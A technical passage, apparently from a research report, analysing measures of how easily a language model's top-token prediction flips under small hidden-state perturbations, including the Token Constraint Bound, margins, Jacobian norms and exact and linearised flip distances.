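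*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) applies the same argument to the logits instead of the probabilities. It shows that a perturbation shorter than $m/(\sqrt2 L)$ cannot flip the prediction, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the map from the input to the logits. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives the same condition. For the final hidden state, $L$ is $\lVert W\rVert$. The gap $g$ is never more than half the margin, so this radius is never smaller than the one from the probabilities. In the Canberra example, the radius is 0.71 from the logits and 0.63 from the probabilities. The difference becomes large for confident predictions, because the gap cannot exceed 1 while the margin can keep growing.

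Such guarantees can be very loose when they cover a whole network. For an ordinary small image network, Tsuzuku and colleagues could guarantee a median radius of only 0.012, while the label-changing perturbations they found had a median length of 0.97.

### When many tokens are almost equally likely

The bound fails most clearly for a flat distribution. Suppose that $N$ tokens each have probability $1/N$ and that every row lies at a distance $r$ from the average row. Then

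$$\lVert J_p\rVert_F^2 = N\cdot\frac{1}{N^2}\cdot r^2 = \frac{r^2}{N}, \qquad \delta_{\mathrm{TCB}} = \frac{\epsilon\sqrt N}{r}.$$

The bound grows with the number of tied tokens. With 1,000 tied tokens and perpendicular rows of length 1, a tolerance of 1 gives a bound of 31.6. Yet after a random perturbation, each of the 1,000 tokens is equally likely to rank first, so the token that was originally first stays there only one time in a thousand.

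Giving one token a logit lead of 0.01 barely changes the bound, but a perturbation of length 0.007 is now enough to flip the prediction, compared with 0.71 in the Canberra example. The flat prediction is a hundred times easier to flip, even though it is 12 times as robust by the bound. This happens because each token has only about 0.1% of the probability, so the ranking can change completely while the probability vector hardly moves.

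Setting the tolerance by the gap corrects the order. The largest safe tolerance for the flat prediction is about 0.000007, which lowers its bound to 0.0002. This bound is about 30 times smaller than the true flip distance, so it is safe but of little use as an estimate.

Liu and colleagues derive a similar square-root law by treating the entries of $W$ as independent random numbers. For flat distributions, their bound is roughly proportional to the square root of the effective vocabulary. This agrees with their measurements on Llama 3.1 8B, where the bound had a correlation of 0.95 with effective vocabulary over 309 diverse prompts. Its correlation with the margin was −0.40, so prompts with a wider margin tended to have a smaller bound, the reverse of what we would expect from a measure of resistance to flips. The margin and effective vocabulary had a correlation of −0.41. From these three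 figures, we calculate a partial correlation of about −0.04 between the bound and the margin, so they have almost no linear relationship across these prompts once we control for effective vocabulary.

The pattern is different when the model is confident. Across 360 prompts modified to produce high confidence, the bound's correlation was 0.08 with effective vocabulary and 0.62 with the margin. The closed form explains why. When one token has almost all the probability, each rival's probability is roughly $e^{-m_j}$, where $m_j$ is the top token's margin over it, so the Jacobian norm falls exponentially as the margins widen. Liu and colleagues treat the top token's own row as negligible and drop it from this approximation. With two tokens, that row has the same norm as the other, so their formula overstates the bound by a factor of $\sqrt2$, but the exponential dependence remains.

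A large bound can therefore mean that one token is far ahead or that thousands are about equally likely, so interpreting it also requires the effective vocabulary. Liu and colleagues interpret the 0.95 as stability that comes from flatness. That is a fair description of how hard the distribution is to move, but not of how hard the top prediction is to overturn.

Part of the problem is the squared weight $p_i^2$, which comes from measuring changes in probability by Euclidean length. The Kullback–Leibler divergence instead compares two distributions by the logarithms of their probability ratios, so a token that goes from 0.1% to 0.2% counts as having doubled. *Jacobian Scopes* gives its second-order form for a change $\delta$ in the hidden state:

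$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^\top\, W^\top\left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\right)W\,\delta.$$

The matrix between the two $\delta$s is a Fisher information matrix, as in First-order Influence. *Prompt Geometry* (2026) compares this measure with Euclidean length and angles between probability vectors, and finds that only this one of the three is calibrated to the divergence between output distributions.

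The trace of the matrix, which determines the average effect of a random perturbation, is $\sum_i p_i\lVert w_i-\mu\rVert^2$, the same sum as before with $p_i$ in place of $p_i^2$. Liu and colleagues explain the difference in one appendix but equate the two sums in another, so anyone implementing the bound should check which one the code computes. The trace is close to 1 for the flat distribution with perpendicular rows, however many tokens are tied, and 0.43 for the Canberra example. By this measure the flat prediction is more sensitive, as it should be. The trace still doesn't use the margin directly, so it doesn't measure the distance to a flip.

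### What the experiments support

Liu and colleagues did not test how often perturbing the final hidden state flips the top prediction, although each trial would take only one multiplication by $W$. Their evidence about the top prediction is therefore indirect, and much of it fits the other interpretation, that the distribution as a whole has become harder to change.

One test changed the geometry directly. For a range of MMLU prompts, it kept the probabilities fixed and moved the rows of the ten strongest rivals halfway towards the top token's row, or away from it by the same amount. As predicted, the bound rose in the first case and fell in the second for 90% of the prompts. The share was 95% when the effective vocabulary was below 20 and 80% when it was above 100. This direction also makes sense for flips, because at a fixed margin a rival needs a larger perturbation to catch up if its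 row is closer to the top token's. But the test only evaluates the formula with altered rows and doesn't examine how a model behaves.

Their test of context contradicts their main hypothesis that effective context produces a larger bound. They wrote 16 prefixes at varying semantic distances from a target prefix and measured the bound at the first generated token. The bound increased with distance ($R^2 = 0.91$), so by this measure predictions were more stable when the context was less relevant. A flatter distribution would explain the result, but they don't report effective vocabulary for these prefixes.

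**In-context examples.** The only evidence here is the "7 days" problem from the first section, taken from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Felix earns \$0.25 per branch and \$60 in total for trimming 12 trees, and the question is how many branches he trimmed per tree. Liu and colleagues varied the worked examples and the instructions, and in every version except the original they added the irrelevant statement that Felix works 7 days a week.

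| Prompt | Answer | Bound | Effective vocabulary | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original question, algebraic examples | right | 8.20 | 1.54 | 3.25 |
| With "7 days" | wrong | 46.97 | 1.04 | 5.23 |
| "7 days", told to think step by step | wrong | 10.95 | 1.44 | 2.09 |
| "7 days", told it is a brilliant mathematician | wrong | 62.14 | 1.03 | 5.98 |
| "7 days", told to use algebra | wrong | 10.38 | 1.33 | 3.62 |
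| "7 days", told to use algebra, near-identical example | wrong | 103.87 | 1.02 | 5.55 |
| "7 days", told to use algebra, no examples | wrong | 49,450 | 1.00 | 11.29 |
| "7 days", told to use formal language | wrong | 58.28 | 1.04 | 5.32 |

In most of these changes, the margin rises along with the bound, which suggests a more stable top prediction. But the size of the bound's increase is misleading. Between the first prompt and the one without examples, the bound grows about 6,000-fold and the margin only 3.5-fold. If the distances between the competing rows are similar, the perturbation needed to flip the prediction also grows roughly 3.5-fold.

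A prediction can have a larger bound and still be easier to flip, as the prompt with the instruction to think step by step shows. Its bound is a third larger than the original prompt's, but its margin is smaller, and the runner-up is 12% as likely as the top token instead of 4%. This prediction is therefore easier to flip, unless the runner-up's row is much closer to the top token's than it is for the original prompt. Effective vocabulary, which is computed from the probabilities alone, ranks the eight prompts in the same order as the bound, except for one swapped pair and one tie.

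On GSM8K, they typically computed the bound just before the first token of the final answer, after the model had written out its reasoning. By then the model may only need to copy a number it has already worked out, so a large bound could reflect confident copying and be weak evidence of how easily the reasoning could have gone another way.

**Text generation.** They also tracked the bound as the model responded to one prompt, which asked it to repeat "banana" exactly five times and then announce that it had finished. The bound dipped around steps 5 to 10 and 20 to 25, and later stayed high, which they associate with a repetitive loop. They present the dips as instabilities that perplexity would hide because it averages over the whole sequence. The dips often coincided with spikes in the probability of the second-best token. This supports the reading about the top prediction, because the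 bound responds correctly when two tokens compete. But it doesn't show that the Jacobian is needed, since the second-best probability is already available at every step.

Liu and colleagues also used the bound to improve prompts. They sorted MMLU and GSM8K questions into "very confident" and "ambiguous" groups, then rewrote the prompts for the ambiguous group to raise both accuracy and the bound. They tested the prompts with paraphrased questions, synonyms, reordered examples and added distractions. For ambiguous MMLU questions, average accuracy rose from 40% to 70%, worst-case accuracy from 15% to 30%, and the average bound from 1,983 to 2,734.

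These figures cannot all be measurements, because the table pairs an average margin of 1.5 with an average effective vocabulary of 1.01. A margin of 1.5 makes the runner-up 22% as likely as the top token, which puts the effective vocabulary above 1.4. Liu and colleagues call the table "illustrative of observed trends". The comparison between groups also raises doubts about the bound as a measure of robustness. With the original prompts, MMLU questions answered very confidently had an average bound of 771.5 and a worst-case accuracy of 80%, so the group with the smaller bound was far more robust.

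The best support for the bound comes from a separate comparison. Prompts chosen to lower the perplexity of the correct answer reached an average accuracy of 70% and a worst-case accuracy of 40%. Prompts optimised with the bound reached 72% and 65%. A gain of 25 points in the worst case, with almost the same average, would be expected if the bound captured resistance to rewording. But the results have no error bars, and the average bounds, between 15 and 36, are far below those in the illustrative table, with no explanation. Liu and colleagues also optimised for accuracy alongside the bound, so the bound's own contribution is unclear. They didn't try choosing prompts by margin, which would have shown whether the Jacobian norm was needed.

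## The smallest perturbation that flips the top prediction

Epsilon-to-flip is the distance from a vector inside the model to the nearest point where a different token ranks first. If $v$ is the vector and $k$ is the top prediction there, then

$$\varepsilon(v) = \inf\{\lVert\delta\rVert : \text{the top prediction at } v+\delta \text{ is not } k\}.$$

The definition uses an infimum because the top tokens are tied at the smallest distance, and the prediction changes just beyond it. Unlike the Token Constraint Bound, this definition needs no tolerance and is unaffected by changes in probability that leave the top token in place.

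The name "epsilon-to-flip" isn't standard, but the quantity is familiar from image classification. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the smallest flipping perturbation an adversarial perturbation. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) lists input margin, minimum distortion and robust radius as names for its length. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) describes this length as the distance to the decision boundary, the set of points where two classes tie for first place. Several of these works call the distance a "margin", but in this report "margin" always means a difference between logits.

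### Place, norm and unit

An epsilon-to-flip of 0.3 means little unless we know whether the perturbation acts on the final hidden state, an earlier one, the embedding of one input token or all the embeddings together. Values from different places are not comparable because the vectors have different scales and a perturbation can grow or shrink as it passes through the network.

The smallest flipping perturbation across all embeddings is never longer than the smallest one confined to a single embedding, and may be much shorter, because perturbing one embedding is a special case of perturbing all of them. To first order, the squared lengths of the tokens' gradients add up. If 100 tokens have equal influence and flipping the prediction through any one of them takes a perturbation of length 1, flipping it through all of them takes a total length of 0.1, and each embedding moves by only 0.01.

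We also have to choose a norm. *Adversarial Examples*, a survey by Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), reports that researchers mostly use the number of changed coordinates, the Euclidean length, or the largest change in any coordinate, called the maximum norm. Adding 0.01 to each of 4,096 coordinates gives a maximum norm of 0.01 but a Euclidean length of 0.64. Lengths below are Euclidean unless stated otherwise.

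Finally, the distance can be absolute or relative to the length of the original vector. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divide by the length of the image before averaging over a dataset. Their average was 0.2 for a small network that reads handwritten digits, but only 0.0019 for GoogLeNet, a large network that classifies photographs. A relative distance stays the same if we rescale the whole hidden state, so it partly avoids the rescaling problem with the Jacobian norm. It still changes if we rescale some coordinates more than others.

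### The exact answer at the final hidden state

After the final normalisation the logits are linear in $h$, so we can solve for epsilon-to-flip exactly. Let $m_j = z_k - z_j$ be the top token's margin over rival $j$. As *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) puts it in general form, the top prediction changes if and only if some rival gains more on the top token than its original gap. A perturbation $\delta$ gives rival $j$ a gain of

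$$(w_j - w_k)^\top\delta \;\leq\; \lVert w_j - w_k\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert,$$

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. To close the gap, $\delta$ must therefore be at least $m_j/\lVert w_k - w_j\rVert$ long. A perturbation of exactly this length along $w_j - w_k$ closes it. The flip comes from whichever rival needs the shortest perturbation:

$$\varepsilon(h) = \min_{j\neq k}\; \frac{z_k - z_j}{\lVert w_k - w_j\rVert}.$$

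The hidden states for which token $k$ is the top prediction form a region with flat sides, at most one for each other token, and the formula gives the distance to the nearest side. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues derived it for linear image classifiers. If the perturbation is measured in another norm, the denominator becomes the dual norm of $w_k - w_j$. For the maximum norm, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $w_k - w_j$.

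*From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) uses the same distances to detect wrong answers from language models. It averages the distance over many strong rival tokens, up to the whole vocabulary, and for Llama 3.2 3B it divides by the length of the hidden state. This average cannot replace epsilon-to-flip, because a single close rival among 1,000 hardly changes the average but alone determines how easily the prediction flips.

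### An example where the runner-up is not the nearest rival

Take $h = (1, 0)$ and three tokens whose rows in $W$ are $A = (2, 0)$, $B = (1.5, 0)$ and $C = (1, 4.9)$. The logits are 2, 1.5 and 1, so A is the top prediction and B is the runner-up.

| Rival | Margin | Distance between its row and A's | Perturbation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| C | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.20 |

The smallest perturbation that flips the prediction makes C the top token, although C starts in third place and its logit trails A's by twice as much as B's does. This perturbation moves $h$ to about (0.960, 0.196), where A and C both have a logit of 1.92 and B has 1.44. B is harder to reach because its row points in the same direction as A's, so most movements of $h$ change both logits in similar proportions, while C's row points in a different direction.

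The measures based on the Jacobian give quite different numbers here. The spectral norm of $W$ is 5.03, so the guarantee from the previous section (the margin divided by $\sqrt2$ times the spectral norm) is 0.07. This is a valid lower bound, but it is almost three times smaller than the true flip distance because it combines B's small margin with C's long row. Centring $W$ reduces its spectral norm to 4.05 and raises the guarantee only to 0.09. The Token Constraint Bound with a tolerance of 1 is 1.06, five times the true flip distance.

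Doubling every entry of $W$ raises the spectral norm to 10.07, but C still needs a perturbation of 0.20 and B one of 1.0.

Epsilon-to-flip is different from the distance from $h$ to a token's row. In this example, $h$ is closer to B's row than to A's, yet A is the top prediction. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) defines each token's region as the set of hidden states closer to that token's vector than to any other token's. The nearest token is also the top prediction when all rows have the same length, but not in general.

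### When the margin is enough

Ngnawé and colleagues point out that, at the final layer, the margin ranks predictions in the same order as the flip distance if all rows are equally far apart. The denominator is then constant, and the runner-up is always the nearest rival.

They tested a more ambitious version of this shortcut on image classifiers trained to resist adversarial perturbations, comparing the logit margin with the flip distance measured at the pixels. The correlation reached 0.86 but was weaker for two of the models. As they also note, even a strict limit on how fast a network's features can change doesn't ensure that the two measures rank inputs in the same order.

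In language models, the rows seem to be close to equal in length. *Geometric Properties of the Voronoi Tessellation in Latent Semantic Manifolds* (Brett, 2026) reports that row lengths vary by less than 5% in Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. A case as extreme as token C, whose row is two and a half times as long as A's, is therefore unlikely there. But the distance between rows also depends on the angle between them. If every row has length $r$, two perpendicular rows are $1.41r$ apart, and two rows with a cosine similarity of 0.8 are only $0.63r$ apart. If the runner-up's row has a similarity of 0.8 to the top token's row and the third-placed token's row is perpendicular to it, a smaller perturbation can flip the prediction to the third-placed token than to the runner-up, as long as the third-placed token's margin is less than 2.2 times the runner-up's. This could happen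 fairly often, since the runner-up may be a synonym or a spelling variant of the top token.

Brett also measured the margin at 256,577 positions in Wikipedia text. The median was 1.03, and 30% of positions had a margin below 0.5. In the six smaller models studied in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, that share was 40 to 51%. In Qwen3.5-4B, the share of positions with a margin below a small threshold grew almost in proportion to the threshold, and about 5% of positions were below 0.065. The margin is a difference between logits, not a distance, although both works call it a "Voronoi margin". Converting it into a flip distance requires the distances between rows.

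The distinction matters when someone tries to make a model more robust. Brett trained Qwen3.5-4B for another 200 steps with an objective that pushes competing tokens apart, and the median margin rose by 28% with no loss on benchmarks. This doesn't establish that predictions became harder to flip, because the training also updated $W$, and scaling up its rows widens every margin without moving any boundary.

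Ordinary training can even bring decision boundaries closer to the inputs. In the image networks that Mickisch and colleagues studied, the average distance from an image to the boundary peaked after the first pass through the training data. It then fell, even during periods when the error rate on new images was still improving.

### Exact distances before the final normalisation

The final normalisation is not linear, but we can still find the exact flip distance for the hidden state $x$ that enters it. In a model with RMS normalisation and no bias terms, the logit of token $j$ is

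$$z_j = \frac{\sqrt D}{\lVert x\rVert}\,\bar w_j^{\,\top} x, \qquad \bar w_j = g \odot w_j,$$

where $g$ contains the learned gains. The factor in front is the same for every token, so only the direction of $x$ determines the top prediction, as *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (2026) points out.

Rival $j$ therefore ties with the top token where $(\bar w_k - \bar w_j)^\top(x + \delta) = 0$. This is again a flat boundary, now passing through the origin. The same argument as before gives the relative flip distance

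$$\frac{\varepsilon(x)}{\lVert x\rVert} = \min_{j\neq k}\; \frac{z_k - z_j}{\sqrt D\,\lVert \bar w_k - \bar w_j\rVert}.$$

The relative distance is the sine of the smallest angle by which $x$ must turn to produce a tie. Rounding errors grow roughly in proportion to $\|x\|$, so the relative distance is the better unit for measuring them.

### The linearised flip distance

From earlier layers or the input embeddings, the boundaries are curved and no such formula exists. Mickisch and colleagues describe the exact problem as intractable for deep networks. The usual approach is to replace each margin by its linear estimate,

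$$m_j(v+\delta) \approx m_j(v) + \nabla m_j(v)^\top\delta,$$

and to solve the linear problem instead:

$$\hat\varepsilon(v) = \min_{j\neq k}\;\frac{m_j(v)}{\lVert\nabla m_j(v)\rVert}.$$

This is the linearised flip distance. The gradient $\nabla m_j$ is the difference between two rows of the logit Jacobian, so the estimate uses only the parts of the Jacobian that affect the ranking. At the final hidden state, those rows are $w_k$ and $w_j$, and the estimate is exact.

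The linearised flip distance can be larger or smaller than the true one. It is too large for the two-token model from the first section, whose logits were $z_A = x^2 + y + 1$ and $z_B = x + y^2$. At (1, 1) the margin was 1 with gradient (1, −1), so the linearised distance is $1/\sqrt2$, about 0.71. Moving that far against the gradient leads to (0.5, 1.5), where both logits are 2.75. But the logits also tie at about (0.83, 1.55), which is only 0.58 from (1, 1).

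The perturbation's direction was wrong. In *SuperDeepFool*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) say that a smallest flipping perturbation ends on the boundary and meets it at right angles. At (0.5, 1.5), the perturbation ends on the boundary but is 45 degrees away from meeting it at right angles. At (0.83, 1.55), it meets both conditions. These conditions are necessary, but they do not prove that no shorter perturbation exists elsewhere.

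Any perturbation that flips the prediction gives an upper limit on epsilon-to-flip. How tight that limit is depends on the search, so a reported flip distance that comes from a search depends partly on the algorithm used. DeepFool, which repeats the linear step until the label changes, found perturbations with a median length of 0.15 on an image classifier. The improved search by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues reduced the median to 0.10.

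### What the Jacobian norm guarantees

The guarantee of $m/(\sqrt2 L)$ from the previous section, where $m$ is the margin over the runner-up, used a Lipschitz constant $L$ that covers every possible input. It is enough for $L$ to be the largest spectral norm of the logit Jacobian on the straight path from $v$ to the nearest flip:

$$\varepsilon(v) \;\geq\; \frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

Since we don't know the path in advance, $L$ has to cover a whole neighbourhood. If it covers all points within a radius $R$, the guaranteed distance is the smaller of $R$ and $m/(\sqrt2 L)$.

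For the two-token model, the spectral norm is 3 at (1, 1) and at most 3.30 within a radius of 0.21. The inequality therefore guarantees a flip distance of at least 0.21, compared with a true distance of 0.58 and a linearised estimate of 0.71. It links the two kinds of measure in only one direction. A small Jacobian norm with a wide margin implies a large flip distance, but a large Jacobian norm doesn't imply a small flip distance.

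Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a sharper version that keeps the rivals apart. If $L_h$ limits how much the final hidden state can move per unit of perturbation at $v$, then

$$\varepsilon(v) \;\geq\; \min_{j\neq k}\frac{m_j}{L_h\,\lVert w_k - w_j\rVert} = \frac{\varepsilon(h)}{L_h}.$$

The flip distance at an earlier layer is at least the exact distance at the final hidden state divided by the greatest amplification between the two. For a perturbation of $h$ itself, $L_h$ is 1 and the inequality becomes an equality. This gives 0.20 in the three-token example, where the spectral-norm version gave 0.07.

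The amplification is hard to estimate accurately. For an ordinary image network, Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that the constant they obtained by combining limits for single layers was about 40 times too large. With an accurate constant for the neighbourhood of each image, the guaranteed distance would still have been only a little over half the size of the smallest label-changing perturbation they found. Most of the looseness therefore came from the constant rather than the inequality.

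### Worst and random directions

Epsilon-to-flip describes the worst direction, and most other directions need a much longer perturbation to flip the prediction. For a single flat boundary at distance $\varepsilon$, only the component of the perturbation perpendicular to the boundary matters. A random unit vector in $D$ dimensions has a root-mean-square component of $1/\sqrt D$ along any fixed line. With 4,096 dimensions this is 1/64, so a random perturbation must typically be about 64 times as long as the shortest one that flips the prediction.

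The distance to the boundary varies widely between random directions. Half of all random pushes point away from the boundary and never reach it. If we allow movement both ways along each random line, the median distance is $95\varepsilon$. The distance is less than $39\varepsilon$ for one line in ten and more than $500\varepsilon$ for another one in ten.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proved the $\sqrt D$ rule for linear classifiers with two classes. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended it to many classes and to partly random perturbations. If a perturbation can take the worst direction within a random subspace of $s$ dimensions, the shortest one that flips the prediction is about $\sqrt{D/s}$ times as long as the shortest with no restriction on direction. When $D$ is 4,096, this factor is 64 for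 a single random direction, but it falls to about 10 when $s$ is 1% of the dimensions, or about 41.

A language model has one potential boundary for every rival token, so a random perturbation could cross any of many boundaries. With a vocabulary of 128,000 and 4,096 dimensions, the theorem by Fawzi and colleagues still guarantees, with a probability of at least 90%, that a perturbation in a random direction must be more than ten times the worst-case distance to flip the top prediction.

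They prove a similar result for curved boundaries, but only if the curvature is very slight. For a single random direction in 4,096 dimensions, the radius of curvature must be at least 20,000 times the flip distance. The boundaries at the final hidden state are flat, so they meet this condition, but for earlier layers it is a strong assumption.

The flip distance remains useful for random noise, provided that we compare it with the right quantity. Suppose that independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ disturbs every coordinate of the final hidden state, and let $\varepsilon_j = m_j/\lVert w_k - w_j\rVert$ be the distance to the boundary with rival $j$. The probability that this rival overtakes the top token is

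$$P_j = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\varepsilon_j}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If $\sigma$ equals $\varepsilon_j$, the probability is 16%, and the noise vector as a whole is about $64\varepsilon_j$ long. We should thus compare the flip distance with the noise per coordinate. Comparing it with the total length of the noise would make almost every prediction look fragile.

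Epsilon-to-flip measures only the distance to the nearest rival, but the distances to other nearby rivals also affect how often random noise flips the prediction. Two predictions can have the same epsilon-to-flip even if the first has one rival at that distance and the second has hundreds. An adversary could flip both equally easily, but random noise will flip the second far more often, unless its rivals' boundaries almost coincide.

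### Fisher eigenvalues and flip distances in text classifiers

In an early experiment on text, *Geometry matters* (Datta, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) compared a sensitivity measure with flip distances for small networks that classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative. The measure was the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix with respect to the text's embedding. This eigenvalue reflects how strongly the output distribution responds, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, to a small perturbation in the most sensitive direction.

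For each of 500 reviews, they moved the embedding along this direction and searched for the shortest length that changed the predicted label. The correlation between the eigenvalue and that length was −0.41 for a convolutional network, −0.36 for FastText (which averages word vectors), and −0.40 for an LSTM (which reads the words in sequence). As expected, more sensitive predictions tended to flip at shorter lengths, but the eigenvalue accounted for only 13 to 17% of the variance in flip length.

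With two classes, we can work out why the relationship is loose. If $p$ is the probability of the predicted class and $m$ its margin over the other, the Fisher matrix is $p(1-p)\,\nabla m\,\nabla m^\top$. Its largest eigenvalue and the linearised flip distance are

$$\lambda_{\max} = p(1-p)\,\lVert\nabla m\rVert^2, \qquad \hat\varepsilon = \frac{m}{\lVert\nabla m\rVert}.$$

The most sensitive direction is that of $\nabla m$, so the search followed the same line as the linearised flip. The eigenvalue and the flip distance both depend on the gradient, but they treat the margin differently. At equal gradients, a prediction with a margin of 0.01 has a flip distance 50 times smaller than one with a margin of 0.5, but their eigenvalues differ by 6%. For confident predictions, the eigenvalue changes more than the flip distance. Going from a margin of 5 to 10 doubles the flip distance and makes the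 eigenvalue about 150 times smaller. A linear correlation also understates a relationship this curved, so the correlation figures don't mean that the eigenvalue carries little information. Comparing the eigenvalue with the margin alone would show how much of that information comes from the gradient.

*Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has since proposed the spectral norm of the Fisher matrix, which is the same largest eigenvalue, as a robustness measure. It has the advantage of requiring no search for adversarial perturbations, but it still measures sensitivity rather than the distance to a flipped prediction.

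In 1,000 Yelp reviews, Datta and colleagues also replaced about a tenth of the words at a time with words that have similar vectors, and recorded how often the label changed. The eigenvalue's correlation with this rate was 0.30 to 0.38, about as strong as its correlation with the flip length.

Even reversing the meaning of movie reviews with very small eigenvalues did not change the convolutional network's prediction. One review originally complained about a "waste of a movie". The network still labelled it negative after "worst" was changed to "excellent", "bad" to "good" and "unfunny" to "funny".

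## How far from a point the derivative still describes the model

The Jacobian norm and the linearised flip distance both rely on the derivative at a single point. The derivative changes as a perturbation moves the input away from that point, and the estimates are useful only if this change is small.

### Curvature and the second-order error

Suppose we move from the starting point along a straight line and follow the margin over one rival. Let $m$ be the margin at the start, $s$ the rate at which it falls there, and $c$ its second derivative along the line. After a distance $t$, the margin is approximately

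$$m(t) \approx m - s\,t + \tfrac12 c\,t^2.$$

The linear estimate drops the last term and predicts a flip at $m/s$. Keeping the term moves the flip to

$$t = \frac{m}{s}\cdot\frac{2}{1+\sqrt{1-2q}}, \qquad q = \frac{c\,m}{s^2}.$$

If $c$ is negative, the margin falls faster and faster, so the linear estimate overstates the distance to the flip. At $q = -4$, the prediction flips at half the estimated distance. If $c$ is positive, the fall slows down and the estimate is too short. At $q = 0.5$, the flip is twice as far away as estimated, and for larger $q$ the margin starts rising before it reaches zero. Since $q$ is proportional to the margin, the estimate tends to be worse for confident predictions, other things being equal.

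Curvature in directions other than the gradient also matters. In the two-token model from the first section, the margin falls linearly in the direction opposite its gradient but bends downwards in another direction, so the linearised distance is too long (0.71 instead of 0.58). A bound that covers every direction uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. If its spectral norm is at most $K$ throughout a neighbourhood, the linear estimate of the margin is off by at most $\tfrac12 K\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ after a perturbation $\delta$. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) states this bound for changes to the weights of medical language models, and *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) proves a version for several outputs at once.

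The bound leads to a guarantee. For a rival to catch up within a distance $r$, the margin must satisfy $m \leq sr + \tfrac12 Kr^2$, where $s$ is now the length of the margin's gradient. Solving for $r$ shows that this rival needs a perturbation of at least

$$\frac{\sqrt{s^2 + 2Km} - s}{K}.$$

In the two-token model, $s$ is $\sqrt2$ and $K$ is 2, so the guaranteed distance is 0.52. This is much closer to the true distance of 0.58 than the 0.21 guaranteed by the Jacobian's spectral norm. $K$ is hard to find in a large model because it has to cover a whole neighbourhood. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* does not estimate $K$ and treats the bound as qualitative.

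Measuring the slope only near the starting point can overestimate how far the input can move before the prediction flips. Du and Ma (2026), in *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion*, give the example of a margin $1 + x - 100x^2$, starting from $x = 0$. The slope there is 1, so the linearised distance is 1, but the margin reaches zero at $x = -0.095$. Within 0.01 of the start the slope never exceeds 3, but applying that limit further out would give a safe distance of 0.33, which is also far too long.

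The Kullback–Leibler approximation from the section on the Token Constraint Bound also holds only within a limited range. *FishBack* (2026) derives a radius within which the third-order error stays below a chosen fraction of the second-order term. This radius is proportional to the response in the least sensitive direction considered. Most directions in a hidden state hardly affect the output, so a radius that covers all of them would be close to zero.

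### Flat regions with sharp borders

In trained language models, the curvature seems concentrated in particular places. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took two prompts and recorded each one's hidden state at the last position after the first layer. They moved from one state to the other in small steps and measured how far the final hidden state had moved at each step.

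For the prompts "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the top predictions were "quiet" and "a". In the smallest Qwen2 model, the output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. The difference between the logits of the two predictions followed a similar curve. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions. For similar prompts, such as two that ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate, so they infer that both hidden states probably lie in the same region.

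They repeated the measurement on 1,000 pairs of unrelated book excerpts. The median curve was close to a straight line for untrained models and became steeper with training and with model size, up to 7 billion parameters. They saw similar results in the GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama families, but not in Gemma. The regions are far larger than polytopes, the cells within which a piecewise-linear network is exactly linear. Hundreds or thousands of internal gates switched sign on a path that crossed a single border.

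A flat interior with a sharp border is a bad case for the linearised flip distance. Suppose the margin along a path is $M\tanh\big(k(d-t)\big)$, so that the flip comes at distance $d$ and $k$ sets the sharpness of the border. Dividing the initial margin by the initial slope gives

$$\hat\varepsilon = \frac{\sinh(2kd)}{2k}.$$

This estimate is always longer than $d$. It is 14.8 when $d = 1$ and $k = 2.5$, and 3.6 when $d = 2$ and the border is softer, with $k = 0.5$. The second prediction is twice as far from a flip, but its estimate is about a quarter as long. A Jacobian norm can mislead in the same way, because it can be small throughout the interior even when a border is near.

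Real hidden states don't have to follow this formula, and the paths that Janiak and colleagues measured lead to other prompts rather than to the nearest point where the prediction flips. When they intervened after the seventh layer instead of the first, the flat parts were less pronounced, although a clear jump remained.

In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) found the same flatness, but also that it depends on direction. They rotated early hidden states towards chosen directions and recorded the angle at which the response near the end of the network passed a threshold. They tested six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, including a Gemma model. Some directions represented a concept, such as gender, and were calculated from the average difference between matched prompts like "He ran home" and "She ran home". By one measure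 of the output, the most responsive direction was up to 70 times as sensitive as the least responsive.

They also compared single concept directions with mixtures of two. If the squared response were a quadratic form, as it is when we calculate it from a Jacobian, the threshold angles for all mixtures of two directions would trace an ellipse, whose shape has an exponent of 2. Random directions gave an exponent of about 2, but concept directions gave about 2.3, which means their curve bulged outwards. For two equally sensitive concept directions, an even mixture therefore needs a perturbation about 5% longer than it would if the curve were an ellipse. This difference is a smaller problem for a derivative than the flatness is.

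### Steps too small for the derivative

Rounding can also stop the derivative from describing the effect of a very small perturbation. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) perturbed the input embeddings of Llama 3.1 8B along the Jacobian's singular directions, using 32-bit arithmetic, and divided the change in the final hidden state by the length of the perturbation. The Jacobian stretches each singular direction by a known factor, called its singular value, and the largest singular value is the spectral norm.

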